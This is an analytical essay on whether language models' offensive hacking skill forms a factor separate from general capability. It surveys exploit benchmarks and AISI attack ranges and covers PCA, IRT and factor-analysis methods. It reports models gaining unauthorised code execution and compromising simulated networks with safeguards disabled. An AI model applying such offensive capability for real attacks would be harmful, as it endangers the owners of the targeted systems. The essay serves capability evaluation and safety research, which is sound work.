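# Whether Offensive Cyber Capability Is a Distinct Factor or Tracks General Capability Across Language Models

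## The question and the tests behind it

A language model's offensive cyber capability is its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software and computer networks. Researchers measure it with tests that range from multiple-choice questions to simulated company networks that the model has to break into. General capability is the single dimension that best summarises a model's scores across many different benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. Models with high general capability usually do well on cyber tests too, but it is less clear whether their cyber scores contain any information that their general scores would not have predicted.

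The answer matters for data filtering, a proposed safety measure in which a developer removes chosen material from the training data so that a model does not learn from it. If hacking is ordinary programming and reasoning skill applied to security problems, deleting every security textbook may reduce a model's hacking ability very little, because the model can work most of it out from what it has learned about how software runs. If some part of cyber skill instead depends on security material, filtering may remove that part, perhaps with little effect on the model's other abilities. But even if cyber skill is separate from general capability, filtering might not remove it, because the skill could come from something other than text.

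### How a model comes by its abilities

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of words of text and computer code through the model and adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions of what comes next. The developer uses the same procedure for manuals, source code, bug reports and forum arguments, most of which aren't labeled as security material. A lecture on how operating systems manage memory is as useful to an attacker as to someone writing a video player.

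Later training shapes what the model does with all this. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and the training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. This method suits programming because a computer can run the code and check whether it works. Many hacking tasks can also be checked automatically, for example by testing whether the target program crashed. A model can therefore gain hacking skill through practice at this stage, without reading any security documents.

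To act, the finished model also needs agent software, which passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output, repeating this until the model finishes or its budget runs out. The model and this software together are called an agent, and a cyber score measures the whole agent. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) ran models under their own uniform program and again under each developer's command-line tool. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited the same flaw in both setups, but gained partial control of a browser component with the uniform program and full control with OpenAI's tool.

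Cyber scores also depend on how much computing power a model uses at run time. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose log-linearly with run-time computing power, so each doubling produced roughly the same improvement, and AISI saw no plateau. Anyone comparing two models' cyber scores therefore first has to check whether both had the same tools and the same limit on computing power.

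### Knowledge questions and capture-the-flag puzzles

The simplest cyber tests consist of knowledge questions, usually multiple choice, on topics such as network protocols or classes of software flaw. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. Careful reading, a good memory for technical text and skill at ruling out implausible options all help a model score well, but a high score doesn't show that the model can apply what it knows. For this reason, Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, doesn't count knowledge alone as a capability. Its *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* defines a capability as the ability to apply know-how to reach a goal.

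Capture-the-flag puzzles require the model to act. They come from competitions in which human teams attack deliberately flawed programs to recover a secret string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 professional-level puzzles from four such competitions. The agent receives a description, starter files and a Linux machine on which it can run commands, and some puzzles add a server that it reaches over a network. An evaluator compares the agent's answer with the key. Another version adds intermediate questions and gives partial credit. The benchmark also records how long the first human team took to solve each puzzle, as a guide to difficulty.

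These puzzles are designed to be solvable, and most are small, so they resemble a programming contest more than work on a real system. Besides security knowledge, the agent needs to write short programs, read unfamiliar code, do some mathematics when a puzzle involves encryption, and abandon bad ideas early.

### Exploit-building benchmarks

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Three benchmarks cover different stages in going from a vulnerability to an exploit, and all of them use vulnerabilities from real software.

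*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. Google's automated bug-hunting service found the flaws, and the projects have since repaired them. The agent receives a written description of a flaw and the source code from before the repair, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The evaluators run that input on both versions of the program, and it must crash the old one but not the repaired one. This criterion is clear, but meeting it falls well short of an attack, since a crash shows only that the flaw is there. Much of the work is reading code, because a project can run to millions of lines and the agent has to trace how an input travels from the program's entry point to the flaw.

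In early CyberGym results from 2025, the best agents solved about a fifth of the tasks, while models that developers had specially tuned for software engineering solved 2% or less. Wang and colleagues concluded that the benchmark complements SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering. That may be true, but the tuned models were small open ones, far behind the leaders in general capability, so their low scores are weak evidence of a separate cyber skill. Turning on extended reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 7.7% to 22.0%, which suggests that general problem-solving matters, although it barely helped Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

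*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests the step after the one CyberGym tests. It gives the agent the vulnerable program, a description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it. The agent must use these to achieve unauthorised code execution, which means making the target run instructions that the agent has no right to run. The 898 tasks comprise 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages) and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. To succeed, the agent must retrieve a secret string that it could reach only by running such instructions. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt to check that the first one used the intended flaw and not an easier one nearby. The tasks require close reasoning about how a running program arranges its memory, and long, sustained work on a single problem.

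With standard defences off and two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not on general release at the time, succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, fewer than the 15 solved by its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, so part of the gap may be because it stopped sooner rather than because it was worse at hacking.

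Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench limits effort to 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool, because a time limit would penalise models that run on slow or busy servers. It also replaces the single pass or fail with 16 graded steps, from reaching the faulty code, through crashing the program, to running code of the attacker's choice. Programs verify every step, with no AI judge. The agent works on one of 41 flaws in V8 with the browser's normal defences on, and receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the fix. The eight public models in the study routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes, but rarely got much further. Mythos Preview reached the final step on 18 of the 41 flaws. A plain pass rate would have given seven of the eight public models a score of zero and hidden any differences between them.

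### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must complete a multi-step attack. AISI built two early ones: The Last Ones, a company network with 32 steps, and Cooling Tower, an industrial control system with seven. According to a summary on the research site LLM Pentest Papers, the model starts on a machine with standard security-testing tools, has a fixed limit on how much text it can read and write, and faces no defenders. Evaluators count the steps it completes and the runs it finishes. AISI reported that in spring 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

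Ranges depend heavily on skills that aren't specific to security, such as planning, keeping track of what has been learnt over a long sequence of actions, and recovering from mistakes. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that handle single tasks well but fail when they must put them in order. Irregular leaves planning and orchestration out of its taxonomy of cyber capabilities because other fields need them just as much, though it grants that weakness in them often holds models back. A range score could therefore track general capability closely even if security expertise were a distinct factor.

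### How strong the models now are

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, is meant to test whether a model can discover and exploit a path through a company network with no intentionally planted route, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In earlier ranges, the designers had planted a weak path for the model to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI made Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps and that it took five months to design, build and secure.

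AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

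The conditions favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. AISI nonetheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", in a statement quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found no successful attacks by that model on fully hardened targets.

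Models are improving so quickly that tests soon become saturated, meaning the leading models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that by the last quarter of 2025 his company considered public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated". Those benchmarks include Cybench, which had been public since 2024. His description was too broad for the harder tests that followed, though some of those were also saturated quickly. ExploitBench appeared in May 2026, and by September OpenAI was reporting a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The security vendor MindFort says that score came from a set of 20 flaws, so it may not be comparable with Mythos Preview's 18 out of 41. *GPT-6 Astra*, noze's commentary on the release, reports that the same model scored 39.0% on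 a version rebuilt with flaws from the preceding three months and 42.4% on ExploitGym.

When every strong model scores 100% on a cyber test, the test is saturated and can't show whether those models' cyber ability tracks their general capability. The same is true when every model scores zero. Zero Energy has results at both extremes, with one model failing every time and two succeeding every time. These results show that the best models are very capable attackers, but three models from one developer are not enough to show where the ability came from.

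### The rival answers

One answer is that offensive cyber capability tracks general capability, so a model that gets better at programming, reasoning and long tasks gets better at hacking as a result. Irregular accepts that coding and cyber skill are probably highly correlated in AI systems, and says there is no good way to draw a clear boundary between them.

The opposing view is that cyber capability is partly distinct, so two models with equal general capability could differ consistently in hacking skill. Irregular's taxonomy also offers some support for this view. It lists developing security tools and malware separately from ordinary coding, despite the large overlap, because in the company's experience the skill is distinct enough to need its own tests.

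Another possibility is that cyber and general capability rise together only because developers work on both. A company with more computing power, better data and more researchers will tend to release a model that is better at both mathematics and hacking, even if the two gains came from separate work. The scores would then rise together from one release to the next while developers kept working on both, and could stop rising together as soon as developers stopped working on one.

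## How a single score for general capability is extracted from benchmarks

Researchers infer a model's general capability from how scores on many benchmarks correlate across models, since no benchmark measures it directly. They mostly use one of two methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Researchers can use the resulting general score to predict a model's cyber scores, so the choice of method and benchmarks affects which models seem to hack better than expected.

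### Principal component analysis

PCA starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst usually standardises the columns first, by subtracting the benchmark's average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Without this step, a benchmark with scores from 10 to 90 would outweigh one with scores from 60 to 75. PCA then gives every benchmark a weight, and a model's result is the weighted sum of its standardised scores:

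result = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

Here z₁ is the model's standardised score on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise larger weights would always produce more variation. Within that limit, PCA finds the weights that make the sum vary as much as possible across models. This sum is the first principal component. The second component is the weighted sum that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first. Later components are found in the same way.

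*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied the method to 19 models and five benchmarks covering general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Each standardised column has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 5. The first component accounted for 4.50 of this, or 90%, and the second for about 7%. All five weights in the first component lay between 0.44 and 0.46, which makes it almost a plain average of the five tests. Researchers interpret a first component as general capability when it has positive weights of similar size on tests of unlike subjects.

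PCA produces a first component from any table, even one of random numbers, because some weighted sum of its columns will always vary most, if only by chance. Analysts therefore run a check called parallel analysis. They generate many random tables of the same shape as the real one, run PCA on each, and keep only the real components that explain more variance than their random counterparts.

The share of variance that the first component explains also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of p tests has the same correlation r, that share is r + (1 − r)/p. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 62.5% for four tests and 51% for forty. A short list of benchmarks will therefore look more unified than a long one even when the tests are equally correlated.

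The first component can also account for a high share of the variance when one test is unrelated to it. Suppose 14 tests correlate perfectly and a fifteenth, a hacking test, is uncorrelated with them. The first component still accounts for 14/15 of the variance, or 93%. The hacking test forms a second component with a variance of 1, and parallel analysis would discard it as noise because the second component of a random table is normally larger than that. PCA can reveal a separate cyber component only if the table contains several cyber tests that vary together.

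### Observational scaling

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used PCA to forecast model performance. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Researchers usually derive one by training a series of models of increasing size, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues instead compared the scores of about 100 existing public models, an approach now known as an observational scaling study.

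Their main analysis covers 77 base models from 21 families. Base models have been pretrained but not trained further, and those in a family share a training recipe but differ in size. The eight benchmarks test general knowledge, common sense (three benchmarks), school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and understanding of several languages. The first component, a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The second component gave most weight to mathematics and programming, and Ruan and colleagues labelled it reasoning. The third mainly reflected programming.

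They then compared these components with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training. Within each family, the first component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

component = a × log(compute) + b

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added about the same amount to the score. The fit was close: R², the share of variation that the fitted line accounts for, was above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. The values of a and b differ between families because some training recipes produce more capability from the same compute. The relationship held even for StarCoder, a family trained specifically on code, and it generally held for the second and third components too. Since the components come from test scores alone, Ruan and colleagues could also place models such as GPT-4 on the scale, although OpenAI hasn't published its training compute.

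The result closest to hacking comes from AgentBench and AgentBoard, collections of tasks in which a model has to act over many rounds, as it does in most cyber tests. Ruan and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's agent score from its three components, which come from simple tests that include no agent tasks. They fitted the curve using only the weaker models and held back the top 10%. The curve accurately predicted the scores of the held-back models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard.

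This is good evidence that agent skill builds on more basic abilities, at least for models of that period. But the prediction used three components rather than one, and the programming benchmark had a large weight for both agent tests. The second and third components account for only about 17% of the variance in the standard tests, but they partly represent programming skill, which was important for acting as an agent. Hacking could likewise depend heavily on something that barely affects the average benchmark.

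Ruan and colleagues also tested their curves on models they had not used to fit them. In May 2024 they published forecasts of how future models would perform on tasks such as arithmetic and unscrambling words. In September they checked those forecasts against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the forecasts held up.

### How much the first component accounts for

With newer and more varied tests, the first component explains less of the variance. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, ran PCA on benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component accounted for about half the variance. The component's weights were all positive and fairly even, with the heaviest on science questions, programming and competition mathematics.

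The second component was on the borderline of what random data would produce. It had positive weights on tests of office work, computer use and building a factory in a video game. It had negative weights on tests of understanding video, predicting physical events from images, and very hard mathematics. Epoch named the component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five with the lowest were all OpenAI models. The component may simply reflect Anthropic's focus on coding agents. The remaining components were no larger than noise.

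PCA needs a complete table of scores, but most models haven't been run on most of these benchmarks. Epoch AI filled each gap using scores from the five most similar models. This assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks will have similar scores on others. The analysis is partly meant to test that assumption, so filling the gaps this way may make the data look simpler than they are.

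In other recent tables, the first component accounts for a larger share of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies factor analysis, a close relative of PCA, to 156 models and ten common benchmarks, and finds a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled less than a quarter of the table. In the largest parts of the table without gaps, they found that two components accounted for more than 90% of the variance.

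They then hid some of the known scores and predicted them from two numbers per model, with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. For 27 models released after the data used for fitting, five known scores predicted the others with a median error of 4.83 points. These errors are small for such a simple description, but half the predictions missed by more than the median, so there could still be an ability that affects only a few of the 133 tests.

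An extra component can reflect the software that models run in rather than an ability. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers 54 benchmarks. With eight models all running in the same agent software, the first component accounted for 73.7% of the variance. Adding results from other agent software reduced that share to 67.1% and raised the second component's to 10.1%, and the second component now reflected the software. GPT-5.5's better result on ExploitBench with OpenAI's own tool suggests that software affects cyber scores too. If one developer's models always run in better software, PCA could produce a component that looks like hacking skill but reflects the software.

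Epoch AI also measured the overlap between benchmarks without PCA, using rank correlations, which show how closely two benchmarks agree on the order of the models. The median was 0.73. Squaring this gives 0.53, so for a typical pair of benchmarks, the ranking on one accounts for about half the variation in the ranking on the other. Epoch's summary gives a median of 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories and 0.79 for those in the same category, but its analysis text reverses the two figures. The summary is probably correct, because it also describes the correlations as nearly as high across categories as within them. The categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with none for security.

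### The effect of release dates

All these figures depend on which models are in the table. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, so a table that spans many years will show high correlations even between tests of unrelated skills. Epoch AI gives the example of the evaluator METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that a model can complete with 50% success. Those results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, and its ranking is more likely to differ from those of other tests because the period is so short.

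Krakauer split the models by period to see whether the first component's share of the variance was changing. On four benchmarks, it was 92% for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% for four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. The fall could mean that models are becoming more specialised, but four models are far too few to distinguish it from chance, and Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor.

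A more direct remedy is to remove the effect of release date from the scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) fits a straight line of score against date for each benchmark, keeps each model's distance above or below the line, and repeats the factor analysis on those distances. This tests whether models that were good for their time on one benchmark were also good for their time on others. The test is demanding because the adjustment removes real growth in general capability along with any coincidental trend. A correlation between hacking and general scores that remained after the adjustment would be much more convincing than one that showed only that both had risen.

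### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

IRT can handle an incomplete table without filling the gaps. The best-known example for language models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed at Epoch AI with researchers from Google DeepMind. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It rests on one formula:

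performance = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Performance is the model's expected score on a benchmark, between 0 and 1. Each model has one capability value, its ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero, so the expected score is 0.5. The expected score rises with capability, and the slope determines how quickly.

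Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On WeirdML the exponent is −0.08 × 4.6, or about −0.37, which gives an expected score of 59%. On ARC-AGI it is −0.21 × 4.6, or about −0.97, which gives 72%.

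| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI sharply separates models near its difficulty level, but scores quickly approach 0% for weaker models and 100% for stronger ones. WeirdML separates models less sharply but over a much wider range.

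A residual is the difference between a model's actual score and its expected score. How large a difference in ability it represents depends on the slope of the benchmark's curve. Near the middle of the curve, one ECI point is worth about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and about 5 on ARC-AGI. A model that scores 10 percentage points better than expected on both is therefore performing about 5 ECI points above its general capability on WeirdML, but only about 2 above it on ARC-AGI. Near 0% or 100%, even a large difference in ability hardly changes the score, so residuals on a saturated test are tiny.

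The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown at the start, so a computer adjusts them together until the formula's predictions are as close as possible to the real scores. Models that have taken more than one test make it possible to compare those tests. If one model has taken an easy and a medium test, and another has taken the medium test and a hard one, their scores on the medium test put both models and all three tests on the same scale.

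The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. For example, adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI value is therefore meaningful mainly in comparison with other models' values, and Epoch AI intends a gain of ten points to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

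The current version is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best estimate. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because scores near the extremes contain little information about ability. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not a model's developer, release date or training compute.

The formula fits quite well. Ho and colleagues compared predicted with actual scores and found an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Their capability values also correlated with the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which were not part of the data, with an R² of 0.85.

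Some of the remaining errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that developers optimise for different things. The pattern resembles Epoch's second principal component, but the two analyses share most of their data, so neither independently confirms the other.

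Textbook IRT uses right and wrong answers to individual questions, but the ECI uses a benchmark's overall score because the individual answers often aren't available. Splitting a benchmark into two halves would therefore roughly double its influence. What counts as "general" depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes and how it divides them, and Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A model that is excellent in one narrow field can have a low ECI.

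### Models with several skills

Ho and colleagues say openly that a single number can't fully describe a model. Several groups have tried using more than one. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using the answers of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. In the simplest, one general ability accounts for everything that the benchmarks have in common. In another, called a bifactor model, every answer depends on two abilities:

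answer = a × general ability + b × ability specific to the benchmark + noise

In the bifactor model, the specific abilities are independent of general ability and of one another. On answers left out of the fitting, this model had an average error of 0.21, compared with 0.23 for a model with a single general ability. It was also better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The improvement is small, and an ability specific to one benchmark may only be skill with its question format. Many leaderboard entries are also modified copies of a few base models, so there are fewer independent models than entries. The bifactor model is still useful here because a distinct cyber ability would appear in it as a specific ability if several different cyber tests shared it.

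*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) is a scaling law that estimates a few hidden skills from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, then predicts benchmark scores from those skills. It assumes that every model family converts size and training text into skills in the same way, except that each family has its own fixed starting level on each skill. It can therefore predict a large model's scores using scores from only the smallest model in its family. On 12 benchmarks, its errors were similar to or lower than those of a version that treated each benchmark separately, so reducing them to a few skills lost little accuracy.

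The researchers got the best predictions from three skills, which they named reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mainly on the size of the model, while knowledge depended strongly on both its size and the amount of text it was trained on. Extra training in following instructions sharply improved instruction following but brought no consistent gain in the other two skills. A single capability score would have blurred this difference. The researchers could see it because the data included many models both with and without the extra training, and because one of the benchmarks tested instruction following directly.

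When Maia Polo and colleagues used two skills instead of three, however, instruction following merged with the others, and when they used four, they could no longer interpret it in the same way. Such labels call for caution because each predicted score depends on a weighted sum of skills, and researchers can mix the skills into new ones and change the weights to compensate without altering any prediction. Test scores alone therefore can't determine which set of skills is the true one. Researchers choose the version that is easiest to interpret and name each skill after the tests with the largest weights.

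A 2026 Bayesian extension of the ECI with four axes has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It gives each model four ability scores and each benchmark four positive weights, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The axes are fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks), and "Legacy QA" (mostly older question-answering tests). The extension predicts left-out scores considerably better than a single axis does.

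But only 6% of its table contains scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs on the same data produced two different sets of axes. The runs agreed on the axes only after the developers added two assumptions: that human experts are at least as good as average people on every skill, and that a new release in a model family is probably better than the previous one. Even then, four of ten runs placed some older models differently. The tests that most clearly define the Legacy QA axis have no results from leading models, so the axis may reflect which models took which tests as much as any real skill.

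### How few cyber tests went in

Ruan and colleagues' eight benchmarks include no cyber test, and neither do the 12 in *Sloth*. The 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* include one, Cybench. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* states that the general index "contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks", and Epoch added 34 to build a separate Cyber ECI.

These analyses could therefore hardly have found a cyber component even if one existed. A single hacking test unrelated to the others would have looked like noise, as in the example of the 15 tests. So a dominant first component in mathematics, science and programming scores is not evidence that hacking ability follows the same component.

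One advantage of the shortage is that cyber tests have almost no influence on the general ECI, so researchers can use it to predict cyber scores without partly predicting a test from itself. But a model that beats its predicted cyber score may just be a good coding agent, because most cyber tests require long stretches of coding and computer use, the skills that distinguished Claude models in Epoch's PCA. To rule that out, researchers would have to compare it with models that are equally good at ordinary agent work.

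## What it would mean for cyber capability to be a distinct factor

A factor is an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from how scores on several tests vary together across models. Calling offensive cyber capability a distinct factor can mean three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

If cyber capability were a distinct factor, scores on cyber tests would share variation that general capability doesn't explain. Among models of equal general capability, those that do well on one cyber test would also tend to do well on another.

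The predictive claim is that models' cyber residuals are larger than noise alone would produce. A model's cyber residual is the gap between its actual cyber score and the score predicted from its general capability. Noise would leave some gap even with a perfect prediction method, because a model that takes the same test twice rarely gets exactly the same score.

The causal claim is that some training choice would change a model's cyber skill without changing its other abilities. Data filtering depends on this property, called causal separability.

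One of these claims can be true while another is false. If the software around one puzzle benchmark happened to suit a single developer's models, those models would beat their predicted scores every time they were tested on it but have no advantage on other cyber tests, so there would be no shared cyber component. If only some developers trained their models to refuse hacking requests, those models would score low on every cyber test and normally elsewhere. This would produce a clear cyber component even if all the models had the same knowledge of hacking. If every developer used the same proportion of security material in training, existing models would hardly differ in whatever they gain from it, so their scores would show no cyber component, but a model trained without the material might still be much worse at hacking.

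### Why a correlation of 0.9 doesn't settle the matter

A made-up example shows what researchers would have to measure to check the statistical claim. Suppose that every cyber test follows this formula:

cyber score = 0.9G + 0.3C + 0.316e

G is a model's general capability, C is an ability that matters only for cyber tests, and e is noise, which differs from test to test. All three are independent and have a variance of 1. The variance of each test's score is the sum of the squared weights, 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.10 = 1, so its correlation with G equals the weight on G, 0.9. A chart of cyber scores against general scores would therefore show a tight band.

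Two such tests have both G and C in common, so they correlate with each other at 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. The partial correlation is what remains of this once the influence of G is removed. The psychologist Charles Spearman gave a formula for it in 1904. For tests A and B it is:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √((1 − r_AG²)(1 − r_BG²))

Here r_AB is the correlation between the two tests, and r_AG and r_BG are their correlations with G. The result is (0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.47. Among models with the same general capability, scores on the two cyber tests would still be moderately correlated.

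Without C, the weight on noise must rise to 0.436 to keep the variance at 1. Each test still correlates with G at 0.9, but the tests have only G in common.

| | With a cyber ability | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of each cyber test with G | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Correlation between two cyber tests | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Partial correlation between them, given G | 0.47 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.9 between cyber scores and general capability isn't enough to tell these cases apart. It also depends on how widely the models differ in G. With the same formula but half the spread in G, the correlation would fall to 0.72, and with twice the spread it would rise to 0.97. The partial correlation would be 0.47 each time.

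A researcher needs about 34 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.47 at the 5% significance level. Even then the estimate would be rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.70. With ten models, only a value above about 0.67 would be significant. If the weight on C were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the partial correlation would drop to 0.21 and the researcher would need about 176 models. The researcher would also have to test the models under the same conditions, and shouldn't count several versions of one base model as separate models.

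An imprecise measure of general capability causes a different problem, because it can create a partial correlation between the cyber tests even when there is no distinct cyber ability. Suppose that 90% of the variance in a general index reflects G and the rest is error. Adjusting for the index then removes only part of G's influence, and the remainder still affects both cyber tests. As a result, the partial correlation is 0.30 instead of zero without C, and 0.63 instead of 0.47 with C.

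The general score should also come from tests other than those under study, because removing a score computed from the same tests can itself produce negative correlations. Krakauer removed the first principal component from five benchmarks and found that the 10 correlations between the residuals averaged −0.24, with 7 of them negative. Krakauer took this as a sign of specialised skills hidden beneath general capability. But that component weights the five tests almost equally, so each model's residuals must add up to about zero. If the residuals have similar spreads, their average correlation must be about −0.25 whether or not models specialise.

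The positive correlations in the same data are more informative. Competition mathematics correlates with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school mathematics correlates with programming at 0.53. These correlations aren't stable, though. The first was 0.92 among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but only 0.13 among models from the following six months, with only a handful of models in each group.

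A real cyber component can also add little to predictions. Suppose scores on a cyber test have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. In the example with C, noise alone produces a typical error of 6.3 points, and predictions from G have a typical error of 8.7, so the predictive claim is true. Adding the model's score on one other cyber test reduces the error only to 7.7 points, and adding its scores on ten reduces it to 6.6.

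A model one standard deviation above average in C, the cyber component, would score 6 points higher than predicted, which is hard to distinguish from noise on a single cyber test. Averaging over ten tests reduces the noise to 2 points, which makes the advantage clear. Researchers therefore need many models to show that a cyber component exists, and many cyber tests to identify which models are strong in it.

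### One general ability or many small ones

Even a well-measured partial correlation of 0.47 wouldn't show that cyber tests share a single ability. Psychologists have argued for more than a century over the same inference in human intelligence testing.

Spearman compared children's results in school subjects with their musical talent and their ability to tell two close tones apart. At one preparatory school, every pair of these measures correlated positively, from 0.40 for music and pitch to 0.83 for classics and French. The correlations also followed a regular order, with classics correlating more strongly than mathematics with each of the other measures. The ratio between the two subjects' correlations was similar for French (1.24), English (1.22) and music (1.24), but higher for pitch (1.47).

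A single general factor would produce this kind of regularity. Suppose the measures have only this factor in common, and call each measure's correlation with the factor its loading. The correlation between any two measures is then the product of their loadings, so the ratio of the classics correlation to the mathematics correlation is the same for every third measure. Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental tasks correlate because they all depend on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

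Spearman found that closely similar tasks had something in common beyond general ability. Two Latin tests correlated at 0.66 and two French tests at 0.71, while the average correlation across the two languages was 0.59. After correcting for measurement error, he estimated that what the Latin tests had in common correlated at 0.86 with what the French tests had in common. Squaring 0.86 gives 0.74, so about 26% of what each language's tests had in common was specific to that language. Cyber tests resemble one another at least as much as two Latin exercises do, so it would be surprising if they shared nothing beyond general capability, but how much they share matters more than whether they share anything.

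Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed with dice that the regular pattern doesn't require a general factor. Each die stood for one small ability, and a pupil's score on a test was the total of a particular set of dice. Two tests correlate to the extent that they have dice in common:

correlation = shared dice / √(dice in test A × dice in test B)

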